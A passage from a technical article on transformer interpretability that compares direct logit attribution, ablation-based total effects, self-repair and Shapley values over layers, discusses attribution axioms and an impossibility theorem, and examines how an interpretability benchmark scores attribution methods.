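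With frozen attention weights and normalisation scales, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features and the embeddings, plus a bias. Each connection in the graph records one term of that sum, so the graph needs no rule for dividing a neuron's output among its inputs. In the one-neuron example, the graph would show connections of $+3$ and $-1$ into the neuron and a separate connection from the neuron to whatever receives its output of 2.

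In exchange, researchers must train a transcoder for every model they want to study. The transcoder only approximates the original MLP blocks, so the features' contributions add up to the real output only if the graph includes an error term for the difference. Contributions assigned to this term have no interpretation. Hong and colleagues say the main limits of methods that rely on learned features are these reconstruction errors and the resources needed for training and for labelling features.

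## Direct contributions compared with interventions

An analyst can freeze attention weights and gates to trace a layer's contribution through later blocks, but the resulting scores still describe a single forward pass. If the analyst removes a layer and reruns the rest of the model, later layers may attend to other positions, activate other neurons and produce different outputs. The model's output can then change by much more or much less than the removed layer's direct contribution.

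### Use, erasure and compensation

Three two-layer toy models show how this happens. In each, the embedding adds nothing to the logit and the final divisor is constant.

| What layer 2 does | Final logit | Direct contributions | Total effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses: layer 1 writes a signal that the readout ignores, and layer 2 adds 2 if the signal is present | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Erases: layer 1 adds 2, and layer 2 subtracts whatever layer 1 added | 0 | 2 and −2 | 0 and −2 |
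| Compensates: layer 1 adds 2, and layer 2 adds whatever is missing to reach 2 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The last column shows how much the logit falls when one layer is removed and the other is run again, so a positive number means the removed layer raised the logit. In the compensation model, removing layer 1 makes layer 2 write 2 instead of 0, and removing layer 2 leaves layer 1's contribution in place. Neither removal changes the logit, although removing both would lower it to 0. The total effects do not sum to the final logit in any of the three models.

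### Removing blocks from a 7-billion-parameter model

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects for every attention and MLP block of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one block's output at the last position with its output on a different prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts to reduce noise. They then measured the change in the centred logit of the model's top token.

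For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a block was smaller than the block's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a block takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later blocks. The two measures were closely related only in the late layers.

To find out why, they calculated the DLA scores of all later blocks before and after each replacement. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the changes in all the scores must sum to the change in the logit. In the compensation model above, for instance, layer 1's score falls by 2, layer 2's rises by 2 and the logit stays the same.

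When a layer's output was removed, later layers responded in two ways. Sometimes a later attention block contributed more than before, as layer 20 did when layer 18's output was removed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered the top token's logit also lowered it by less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

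The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit on the removed block's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance. Almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks there. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, as layer 1 does in the model where layer 2 uses its signal. The last layers had mainly direct effects, since few layers remained to respond.

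Researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 Small suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused these heads to form. The Chinchilla-style model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

### Removing single heads

Removing a whole block is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed individual attention heads in 2024, using a million tokens of ordinary text for Pythia-1B and tests on several other models. They defined self-repair as

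$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was incomplete on average but varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that hardly predicted the effect of removing the head.

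Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, and part comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and DLA's prediction of $x$ is more than three times the actual drop.

A few neurons often account for much of this response. On over 40 percent of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the loss of one head made up for at least 10 percent of that head's direct effect. Each MLP block in the model has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons involved change with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens.

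Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair need not ruin a search for important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. A researcher who also wants to measure the size of an effect can't rely on this argument.

### An erased write with a high DLA score

Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced erasure to specific heads in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. To measure how much of a head's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they used the ratio

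$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if $a$ contains the full output, 0 if it contains none and negative if $a$ points the other way.

One study followed the output of L0H2, a head in the first layer, through the residual stream on 300 prompts from the model's training data. It measured the stream's component along that output, as a ratio to the output's own size. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote to the stream and stayed there until the third layer, where it fell to about 0. Six attention heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, with a median combined ratio of −0.903.

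Dao and colleagues tested whether the six heads write this vector in response to L0H2 or would write it anyway. They subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the third layer's heads copy and left the rest of the model unchanged. Most of the erasure disappeared, so it depends on L0H2.

Dao and colleagues then looked for prompts on which L0H2 had a high DLA score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top". Replacing the text a head received with unrelated text hardly changed L0H2's score, but it greatly changed the scores of the other heads they tested. A head can't identify "bottom" as the right word without information about the prompt, so they concluded that L0H2's score did not reflect a real contribution to the answer.

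DLA's total is still correct because it includes the negative scores of the six heads that erase L0H2's output, but L0H2's score alone does not measure a lasting contribution. Across about 30,000 token positions, L0H2's DLA scores had a correlation of −0.716 with those of the part of the erasing heads' output that came from L0H2. An analyst could group L0H2 with the heads that erase its output, but finding such groups requires interventions or a method that traces the path between the heads.

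The prompts were chosen to produce misleading scores, and gelu-4l is tiny, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how often. In a workshop version with the same title, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) say only that DLA can mislead because it does not account for erasure.

### Opposing writes in larger models

More recent evidence suggests that layers in large models often cancel part of one another's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions in which different layers write, using about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means at right angles. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds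 of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Phi.

To test for a causal link, researchers varied the strength of one layer's write in the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition to the write grew almost in proportion to its strength. When they removed the write entirely, some layers wrote in the removed write's direction, which resembles the compensation model.

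A layer can weaken some parts of what the previous layer wrote and strengthen others. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how the next layer would respond to small changes in many directions. Along some of the main directions of the previous layer's write, it cancelled a change almost completely, while along others it increased the change by about half. A layer's write can therefore contain both temporary and lasting parts.

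These results concern whole writes, not their effects on a particular token, so they don't measure how much of a DLA score later layers cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, instead measured contributions to the predicted token's logit, counting each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head separately. Across 18 models, the contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. Such cancellation is common, but it isn't necessarily erasure, because two components may respond in opposite ways to the same input without either responding to the other. Removing one would then leave the other's contribution unchanged.

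### Skipping layers in Llama and Qwen

Csordás and colleagues examined how much later layers depend on earlier ones by skipping a whole layer at a time. If $w_l$ is the normal write of a later layer and $\bar w_l$ is its write after the skip, they measured

$$\frac{\lVert w_l - \bar w_l\rVert}{\lVert w_l\rVert}$$

and took the largest value over token positions and prompts.

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping a layer in the second half changed these additions much less, but could affect the model's output as much as skipping an earlier layer. These late layers therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

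In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen token and measured the changes at the tokens after it. Skipping late layers hardly affected those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top of the network.

The smaller Qwen 3 models showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers barely used one another's results from earlier tokens. From around layer 40, the model began to combine that information, and the results of all the previous layers then seemed to matter.

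If later layers hardly respond to a write, its direct effect should be close to its total effect, apart from any change in the final divisor. The Llama results suggest that DLA is a better guide to the effect of removal in the second half of a network than in the first. But in the Chinchilla-style model, compensation was strongest after layer 23 of 32 was removed, which is in the second half. The studies used different models and tasks, and measured different things. A change that is small compared with a layer's whole write can still be large along the direction of one token, so a small value in the skipping experiment doesn't rule out self-repair of a particular logit.

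### Backups and standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the components that respond in self-repair are already active in the intact model, where they oppose the signal. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like a repair. Self-repair is often described instead as a backup component switching on when another fails.

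One study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether a statement is true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, replacing the activations of just one or two MLP neurons with their activations on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53 to 57 percent.

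Complete removal can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response, because it tests only one altered value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the neurons' activations in steps. On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation and 0 is halfway between them. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

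$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more to the right answer as the original signal weakens. Of the 81 later components examined, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a reliably positive one. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in the results at two intermediate doses, depending on the model.

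In the compensation model, layer 2 adds $2-a$ to the logit when layer 1 adds $a$, so layer 2's response is a line with a slope of −1. McGrath and colleagues used a switch in their toy model of self-repair, where the later component writes nothing if the earlier write is normal and the full amount otherwise. The two rules give the same result when layer 1 writes its normal 2 or writes 0. If it writes 1, layer 2 adds 1 under the linear rule and 2 under the switch.

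Ahmad and colleagues present standing opposition as the general explanation of self-repair. Their evidence supports it as a common mechanism, but they tested the large models on only one task and chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsity. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test each followed a straight line with a negative slope. A different mechanism could explain the other three. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked in the four larger models.

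### Total effects and exact sums

Nguyen justifies leaving downstream effects out of IG-Lens by saying that "one cannot have both" total effects and an exact sum. That is true of the total effects of removing single layers, which in the compensation model are 0 and 0 and don't add up to the logit of 2. But Shapley values calculated by rerunning the model include downstream effects and do add up to 2.

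Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the layers in the set $S$ run and the others write nothing. Each layer that runs calculates its write from the stream it actually receives. In the compensation model, the output is 0 with neither layer and 2 with either layer or both:

| Order in which the layers are added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, then layer 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Layer 2, then layer 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
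| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Every order starts with no layers and ends with all of them, so the changes along the way always sum to $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$, however the layers interact. The layers' average changes over all orders therefore have the same sum. This also holds for probabilities. If the 2 is a difference between the logits of two tokens, the probability of the favoured token rises from 0.5 to 0.881, and each layer receives half the increase, 0.190.

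Nguyen's statement is therefore true only if each score must equal the effect of removing that one layer from the complete model. It is false if the scores only need to include downstream effects and sum exactly, because Shapley values do both. However, a Shapley value is an average over many experiments, so it may not equal the effect of any single removal. In the compensation model, for example, no single removal changes the logit by 1.

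When the analyst chooses every layer and uses the embedding as the baseline, IG-Lens corresponds to one of these orders, the order in which the model runs its layers. The scores in the compensation model are then 2 and 0. The Shapley value also includes orders in which a later layer is present before an earlier one, and those orders show that layer 2 could have made layer 1's contribution.

DLA does not give total effects either, although Nguyen recommends it for that purpose. In the compensation model, DLA gives 2 and 0, while the total effects are 0 and 0. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by their direct scores, then tests the selected heads with interventions. It does not assume that the scores add up to the measured effect.

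Compensation also complicates the ablation test that Nguyen proposed for IG-Lens. In the example, layer 1 receives the whole score, yet removing that layer has no effect. A failed test could therefore mean that the score was wrong or that another layer compensated for the removal.

### Redundant layers and layers that need each other

Shapley values also have a limitation: they can be the same for two layers that can replace each other and two layers that must both be present. In the toy model where layer 2 uses layer 1's signal, neither layer adds anything alone, but together they add 2. Whichever layer joins last is credited with the 2, so averaging over the two orders gives each layer a Shapley value of 1, as in the model where the layers can replace each other. The total effects distinguish the two cases, because each layer's total effect is 0 when the layers can replace each other and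 2 when both are needed.

Components of trained models can be redundant or work in combination. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested every combination of ten attention heads from GPT-2 Small on name completion. Heads with the same role were mostly redundant, while a pair from the early part of the circuit mostly worked in combination.

Differences between single and joint removals can reveal such relationships without the full calculation. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers twice. It measures how much the loss rises without the second run of particular layers, in thousandths of a nat per token:

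| Layers whose second run is removed | Sum of three separate effects | Effect of removing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24.65 | 8.07 |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 19.79 | 3.61 |
| 7, 11 and 15 | 16.32 | 16.49 |
| 8, 12 and 16 | 15.27 | 15.81 |

For neighbouring layers, the separate effects add up to far more than the joint effect. This is consistent with layers that depend on each other, since removing one already loses much of what the group provides. If the layers compensated for each other, the joint effect would be larger than the sum. For layers spaced further apart, the sum is close to the joint effect. The paper does not identify the mechanism, and second runs may interact differently from ordinary layers.

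### What counts as removal

All these results depend on what replaces a removed write. Setting the write to zero is simple but may produce a stream unlike any the model saw in training. Using the layer's average write keeps the stream more typical. Using the layer's write from another prompt supplies a value that is realistic for that prompt but adds noise.

The choice can change Shapley values completely. Suppose that in the compensation model, layer 1 adds 1.5 to the logit on an average prompt, so layer 2 adds 0.5. If each missing layer writes its average, the logit on the original prompt is as follows:

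| Layers that run normally | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Layer 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Using averages instead of zeros as the baseline changes the Shapley values from 1 and 1 to 0.25 and −0.25. The new values sum to zero because the average baseline already has a logit of 2, the same as the prompt. They measure how this prompt differs from a typical one, rather than why its logit is 2 instead of 0.

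Ahmad and colleagues make a related point about total effects. If a neuron's activation is $m$ halfway between a statement and its partner, and the two activations differ by $\Delta$, replacing it with the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

Replacing every activation with zero or with the same average therefore gives a different dose on each pair of prompts, and a very large one when $\Delta$ is small. These uncontrolled differences may cause some of the noise observed in self-repair.

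The effect of an intervention also depends on which token positions it changes. McGrath and colleagues replaced a block's output only at the last token, so information the block had written at earlier tokens was still available. Skipping a layer at every position removes that information too and will often have a larger effect.

### Cost and published uses

Rerunning a 32-layer model for every subset of its layers would take $2^{32}$ runs per prompt, or around 16 months at 100 runs a second. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* gives a higher count of $32 \times 2^{32}$ because it counts the evaluations separately for each layer.

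Sampling random orders takes far fewer runs than using every order. With 32 layers, each sampled order needs 31 new runs, plus two that all orders share, so 200 orders take about 6,200 runs. The estimates are noisy, but they still sum exactly to the total change, because the changes in each sampled order do.

Exact calculation is practical when there are few components. The study of ten heads in GPT-2 Small needed 1,024 combinations, which took about 21 minutes on one processor for five samples of prompts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which have only eight combinations.

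Most published uses on whole layers aim to make models smaller, so they divide up task performance instead of the probability of one token. An early example for attention heads, *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022), uses the scores to find heads that interfere with particular languages in multilingual models. *TACTICL* (2026) evaluates every subset of layers in TabPFNv2, a transformer for tabular data, on 47 datasets. It calculates separate scores for deleting layers and for substituting something that takes less compute. Under substitution, the first three layers seemed safe to compress, but layer 11 did not. For large language models, *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible and estimates layer contributions with a substitute that takes less compute.

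Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for the contribution of each attention and MLP block to accuracy on six sets of questions, using Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. To save time, they removed at most four blocks at a time, and only adjacent ones. They justified the limit on the grounds that a model missing many blocks performs at chance, so removing or restoring one more block makes no difference.

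Leaving out those near-zero changes makes the scores too high, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores no longer have to sum to the model's accuracy above its baseline. Zhang and colleagues expect the ranking to remain accurate, but that depends on distant blocks interacting only weakly. Csordás and colleagues found that layers that build on each other's output are not always close together, which makes that assumption doubtful.

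In all three models, a few early blocks received a large share of the total score. The three highest-scoring blocks received 29 percent of it in Llama 3 8B and about 37 percent in each of the larger models. These three always included the first attention block and the first MLP block (in Mixtral, the MLP blocks are mixtures of several smaller networks). Removing one of the high-scoring early blocks reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing.

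Part of the damage from removing the first block may come from the method of removal, since later layers never had to work without that block's output during training. Even so, direct logit attribution (DLA) would probably rank the layers very differently than removal does. Early layers in the Chinchilla-style model had almost no direct effect on the answer, even where removing them did considerable damage.

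## What completeness and linearity do and do not guarantee

DLA and removal can rank the same layers very differently, so a researcher has to choose between methods. Researchers often do this by comparing the methods' formal properties, above all completeness and linearity. These properties make scores easy to add up and compare, but many methods satisfy both and still disagree. Scores that satisfy both also do not necessarily predict reliably how the model would respond to a change.

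### Many methods satisfy both

Suppose we hold every write at its recorded value and choose any path from the embedding to the final state. The gradient theorem makes the resulting scores complete. They are also linear, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. If $f$ and $g$ are two outputs of the readout, such as the probabilities of two tokens, then

$$\int_0^1 \nabla(af+bg)\cdot w_l\,c_l'\,d\alpha \;=\; a\int_0^1 \nabla f\cdot w_l\,c_l'\,d\alpha \;+\; b\int_0^1 \nabla g\cdot w_l\,c_l'\,d\alpha .$$

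Linearity holds only if the attributions for $f$ and $g$ use the same path. Some variants of Integrated Gradients choose the path based on the gradient, which preserves completeness but not linearity.

Averages over several paths are complete and linear too. In the two-layer example with a live divisor, layer 1 scores 0.417 if its write comes first and −0.021 if it comes second. An analyst could give the first order a weight of $p$ and the second a weight of $1-p$:

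$$A_1 = 0.417\,p - 0.021\,(1-p), \qquad A_2 = 0.461 - A_1 .$$

Every $p$ between 0 and 1 gives a complete and linear method, so layer 1 can have any score from −0.021 to 0.417, and the two properties don't determine whether the layer helped.

An analyst who has settled on completeness and linearity still has to choose a path and a baseline. Sarpong and Commey's claim that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep is therefore only partly true here.

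Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness also does not guarantee sensible scores for individual features when the path can turn back. With conductance, for example, a neuron whose activation rises along the path but ends at its baseline value can receive a nonzero score. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive, keeps only linearity, and builds attributions by adding up the attributions of very simple functions.

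Sundararajan and colleagues also propose implementation invariance, an axiom requiring that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions. This makes sense for input features, but two such networks can divide the computation differently among their layers, and a layer attribution should reveal the difference. The axiom can reasonably apply to the readout, but not to the whole network.

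### Equal writes and equal scores

Symmetry rules out some methods. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the function's output. A symmetry-preserving method gives such features the same score whenever they have the same value at the input and the same value at the baseline.

The readout receives only the sum of the writes, so swapping any two of them leaves the output unchanged. For fixed writes, symmetry therefore means that equal writes get equal scores. Telescoping fails this test in the saturation example, where it gives the two equal writes scores of 0.381 and 0.101. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value pass it, and both give each write 0.241.

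Symmetry still doesn't single out one method. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single path that preserves symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, found a counterexample. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another, in which feature $i$ moves from its baseline $x_i'$ to its final value $x_i$ along

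$$\gamma_i(t) = x_i' + (x_i - x_i')\,t^{(x_i-x_i')^2}.$$

The method preserves symmetry because features that change by the same amount move together, but the path is not straight because other features move at different rates. Under the same rule, in the two-layer example with a frozen divisor, layer 1's write grows as $t^{36}$ and layer 2's as $t^{4}$, so most of layer 2's write arrives before most of layer 1's. Layer 1 scores 0.287 and layer 2 scores 0.174, compared with 0.346 and 0.115 on the straight path.

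Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path. Simplicity is a fair reason to prefer that path, but it does not make the path unique. Averages over several paths can also preserve symmetry, as *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes, and the Shapley value is one such average.

### When order should matter

Sometimes an analyst wants equal writes to get different scores. In the saturation example, the first write is the one that makes the token a clear favourite, and equal scores don't show this. Telescoping is better for finding the depth at which a prediction becomes readable, which is what Nguyen designed IG-Lens to do.

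Nguyen's code adds up the absolute values of the scores, but the paper proposes a better rule for future tests, which is to find the earliest layer at which the signed running sum reaches a chosen share of the total and stays at or above it. For the word "capital" in the Vietnam example, the running sum is 0.959 at layer 12, 0.992 at layer 13, 0.911 at layer 14 and 0.991 at layer 15. With a threshold of 95 percent, the sum first passes the threshold at layer 12 but falls below it at layer 14, so the rule selects layer 15.

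*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye et al., 2019) offers a more general way to treat order, developed for input features. It averages marginal contributions over orders, as the Shapley value does, but lets the analyst give some orders more weight. The scores remain complete and linear and lose only symmetry. One of the paper's weightings allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. Each transformer layer can affect all later ones, so only one order qualifies, and the result is telescoping.

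The motivation for dropping symmetry only partly carries over to layers. Frye and colleagues want to represent causal relations in the data. They distinguish this from earlier work that treats the model's own computation as the causal process and finds ordinary Shapley values sufficient. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) gives a similar reason for dropping symmetry, since ordinary Shapley values may fail to distinguish strongly correlated features. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) notes that an analyst may prefer to credit either root causes or immediate causes. For layers, crediting immediate causes would mean adding the last write first, which would swap the scores of the two equal writes.

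Order is a poor basis for comparing components that work in parallel, such as the heads of one attention block, because any order among them is arbitrary. An analyst can still telescope across layers and then divide each layer's score among its heads with Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. Each layer's total stays the same, and heads in the same layer with equal writes get equal scores.

### The impossibility theorem

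Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether complete and linear scores help a user predict how a model responds to a change. Their examples include whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

In the formal version, the user wants to know how the output depends on feature $j$ when that feature stays within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value and the other features stay fixed. There are two candidate answers, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$. For example, the output might rise with the feature under $g^{(0)}$ and fall under $g^{(1)}$. The user must choose between them using only the attribution scores and, optionally, a coin toss.

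Specificity and sensitivity measure how well a decision rule works. Specificity is the probability of accepting $g^{(0)}$ when it is correct, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting $g^{(0)}$ when $g^{(1)}$ is correct. Each is evaluated on the model where the rule does worst, among all models that fit the candidate.

The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The baseline must put some probability outside the range of values that the user is asking about. An all-zero baseline usually does.
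- The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, while linear models don't.

Under these assumptions, every decision rule that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

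"No better than random guessing" means that a user can reach this limit while ignoring the scores, since rejecting $g^{(0)}$ with probability $\tau$ gives a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$.

The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. Suppose a model depends only on feature $j$. By linearity and completeness, the feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline. We can therefore give the feature any score by changing the function near the baseline, without changing its behaviour near the input.

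For example, take an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and these three functions, with straight lines between the points:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the input | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Falling near the input | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Rising near the input, higher at the baseline | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | −3 |

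The first two functions have the same score but respond to an increase in opposite ways. The first and third behave identically near the input but have scores with opposite signs. The gradient at the input does not satisfy completeness, but it gives the correct direction in all three cases.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, both of which satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

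Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because scores that fail in the worst case may still be informative about typical models. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular form of the Shapley value, were close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

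### The theorem applied to layers

Whether the theorem matters for layers depends on which function the scores describe. With a frozen divisor, a logit is a linear function of the writes, so the theorem's assumption of a rich set of models does not hold. DLA scores predict changes to this function exactly, because multiplying the write of a layer with score $a$ by $c$ changes the frozen-scale logit by $(c-1)a$. In the two-layer example, halving layer 1's write therefore lowers the frozen-scale logit difference by 1.2.

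When the divisor is live or the output is a probability, the function is no longer linear in the writes. The readout is too specific a function for the theorem to apply directly, but the same kind of mistake is possible. For example, Integrated Gradients with a live divisor gives layer 1 a positive score of 0.26, but making that layer's write 10 percent longer lowers the logit difference from 3.2 to about 3.17 because the divisor grows. The analyst can easily avoid such mistakes by making the change and applying the readout again.

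The problem is more serious when the rest of the network responds. The later layers can represent a wide range of functions, which is the situation the theorem describes. For scores based only on recorded writes, there is also a simpler argument that doesn't depend on completeness or linearity. Suppose that in two networks, layer 1 adds 2 to a logit and layer 2 adds nothing:

- In the first network, layer 2 never writes anything, so removing layer 1 lowers the logit by 2.
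- The second network is the compensation model, so removing layer 1 has no effect.

Both networks have the same writes and final state, so any method that uses only these must give them the same scores, even if it satisfies all the axioms. Shapley values calculated by rerunning the networks differ between the two.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly. They estimate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to check whether it relies on any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent. Questions about layers often take far fewer evaluations. One rerun without a particular layer shows how removing it changes a prediction, so testing every layer of a 32-layer model separately takes 32 reruns.

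The theorem therefore counts against using an exact sum as evidence that DLA scores predict the results of an intervention, but not against using DLA to account for a logit.

### Matryoshka Attribution

If the goal is to find components that drive a behaviour, the scores don't have to add up. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) gives up both completeness and linearity and learns an ordering of components. It gives each component one score for a whole task, such as name completion, and improves the scores by gradient descent.

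The training data consist of pairs of prompts with different answers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program picks a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. It gives component $H$, with score $s_H$, the weight $\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is chosen so that the weights sum to $k$.
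3. It runs the model on the first prompt. Each component's output is $\alpha_H$ times what it computes in that run plus $1-\alpha_H$ times its output on the second prompt. Later components respond to these altered outputs.
4. It adjusts the scores to increase the logit of the first prompt's answer relative to the second's.

Because $k$ varies, the program learns one ranking that should work for small and large sets of components. The method is named after Russian dolls because the sets are nested.

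Arora and colleagues prove that the scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score changes $c_k$ by the opposite amount and leaves the weights unchanged. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 are therefore equivalent to scores of 12, 11 and 10, so their sum can't represent a change in output. Linearity fails because, in a function with only one component, the component's weight must equal $k$ whatever its score, so training never moves the score from its starting value of zero. If the scores were linear, every component of a larger additive function would then have to score zero as well.

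After one step of simple gradient descent, the method's expected scores are approximately proportional to Integrated Gradients scores that give more weight to the middle of the path, minus their average. Further training moves the scores towards the ordering that performs best on the task.

Arora and colleagues note that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method and that the method optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The second point is more important, because a method that violates the theorem's assumptions can still fail. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it performs.

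### What the benchmark rewards

Matryoshka Attribution leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The relevant part of the benchmark tests how well a method finds the components a model needs for a task. This part covers 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B.

The evaluation keeps the top-ranked components and replaces the outputs of the rest with their outputs on a second prompt. It then measures the logit difference between the two prompts' answers. Faithfulness is this difference, rescaled to be 0 when the evaluation replaces every component and 1 when it keeps them all. The main score, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1 to 100 percent.

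A score of 5.6 means the reduced models prefer the right answer far more strongly than the full model. This is possible because the ranking puts components that oppose the answer last. Suppose three components independently add 3, 2 and −4 to a logit difference, which is 0 when all of them are replaced. The full model's difference is 1. Keeping only the first two gives 5, so faithfulness is 5/1 = 5.

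The benchmark has a second measure, the circuit-model distance, which is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the performance ratio is more useful for finding components that help a model do well, and the distance for explaining everything the model does, including behaviour that hurts its performance. An ordering with an average performance ratio of 5.6 must have an average distance of at least about 4.6, where 0 is best. The result is therefore evidence that the method finds helpful components, but not that it reproduces the model's behaviour.

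Arora and colleagues criticise the performance ratio themselves. Very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide low faithfulness at others. Large sets also dominate the score, because sets with at least half of the components take up half of the curve's horizontal range. Even a random order gets about 0.25 from that range, because faithfulness must reach 1 once the set includes every component. They propose compactness as another measure, which rewards small sets that still produce the right answer. On compactness, their method beats Integrated Gradients for some kinds of component and comes close behind for others, so its advantage is much smaller than on the leaderboard.

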